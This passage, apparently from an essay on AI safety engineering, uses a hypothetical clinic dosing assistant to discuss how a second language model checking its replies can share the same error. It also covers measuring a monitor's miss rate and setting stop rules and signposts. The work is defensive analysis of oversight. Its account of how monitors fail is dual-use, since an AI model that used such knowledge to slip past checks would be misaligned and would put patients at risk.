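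The figures for a later update are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it does not give the starting rates or the number of conversations tested. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which would cut unsafe ones by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters. OpenAI also checked ordinary chats for lost quality and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the new safety notes.

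### When the model and the check make the same mistake

Suppose the clinic uses a second language model to check every reply, and it misses 5% of the errors planted in a test. The assistant gives a wrong dose 0.3% of the time when the context includes another drug's leaflet. A manager multiplies the two rates and expects 0.015% of these replies, or about one in 6,700, to reach patients with a wrong dose.

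But if the second model reads the same leaflet, it may make the same mistake and conclude that 50 mg is right. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{wrong dose reaches patient}) = P(\text{wrong dose}) \times P(\text{check misses it} \mid \text{wrong dose})$$

where the last term is the miss rate for the errors this assistant actually makes. If the check misses 80% of those, 0.24% of replies will reach patients with a wrong dose, 16 times the manager's estimate.

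Physical safeguards can fail together for a common reason. One of Leveson's examples is the chemical plant at Bhopal, where poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined many layers of protection, and the refrigeration had been turned off. A human check can have the same problem. Walsh and Schulker warn that giving doctors the final decision would help only if the doctors did not share the algorithm's bias, and that people may trust an algorithm too much.

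The clinic should make the check more independent by comparing the dose with the patient's prescription and keeping the leaflet out of the check's context. It should also measure the check's miss rate on the assistant's real errors. If the check catches all six from the original 2,000 replies, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. Showing that it misses no more than 1% would take about 300 real errors, all of them caught. At an error rate of 0.3%, the investigator would need about 100,000 replies to collect that many. Resampling from just after the assistant has confused the two drugs would produce errors much faster, but only errors of that type.

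### When should the service stop?

*Engineering a Safer World* proposes a rule that a chemical plant shut down production if its safety devices aren't working. Likewise, the clinic's assistant should not answer dosing questions while the dose check is offline.

The clinic can also count the wrong doses that the check blocks. If errors continue at the earlier rate of 38 a month and the check catches nearly all of them, it would block about nine a week. If managers suspend dosing replies whenever the weekly count reaches 20, chance alone would trigger a suspension about once in 20 years. The count would have about a 92% chance of reaching 20 in the first full week if the error rate tripled, and about a one-in-three chance each week if it doubled. A week with no blocked doses would also need investigating, because it would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 weeks. The check may have stopped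 working, or the assistant may have started writing doses in a form the software can't read.

Wrong doses that get past the check need a much lower stop level. A sensible rule is to suspend dosing replies after one confirmed case until someone finds out how it got through. These cases are hard to find. If a pharmacist reads 1,000 random replies a month, the sample will include at least one error in about 63% of months when the error rate is 0.1%, but in only about 10% when it is 0.01%. Patients therefore still need an easy way to report errors. During a suspension, the clinic would have to handle about 1,300 dosing questions a day some other way, so it needs a plan for staffing the telephones before it sets a stop level. Without that plan, managers will be reluctant to suspend the replies.

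Counts can reveal a problem only after errors have begun. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) suggest *signposts*, which are changes that may violate the assumptions behind a safety control and should prompt a new assessment. Leveson argues that an indicator for catalyst changes could have controlled that risk at Moerdijk. Signposts for the clinic might include a new model version, a new tablet strength or a different leaflet supplier. The clinic should repeat its tests after any of these changes.

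If wrong doses reach patients again, *Engineering a Safer World* would have the investigator ask whether the fix failed, whether the same underlying causes brought the danger back, or whether the original analysis missed something. With sampled outputs, a recurrence may also be within the rate the clinic accepted. If the limit is one in 100,000, or about five wrong doses a year, one more case would not show that the fix had failed. Three in one month would be much stronger evidence, because at the accepted rate that would happen in fewer than 1% of months.
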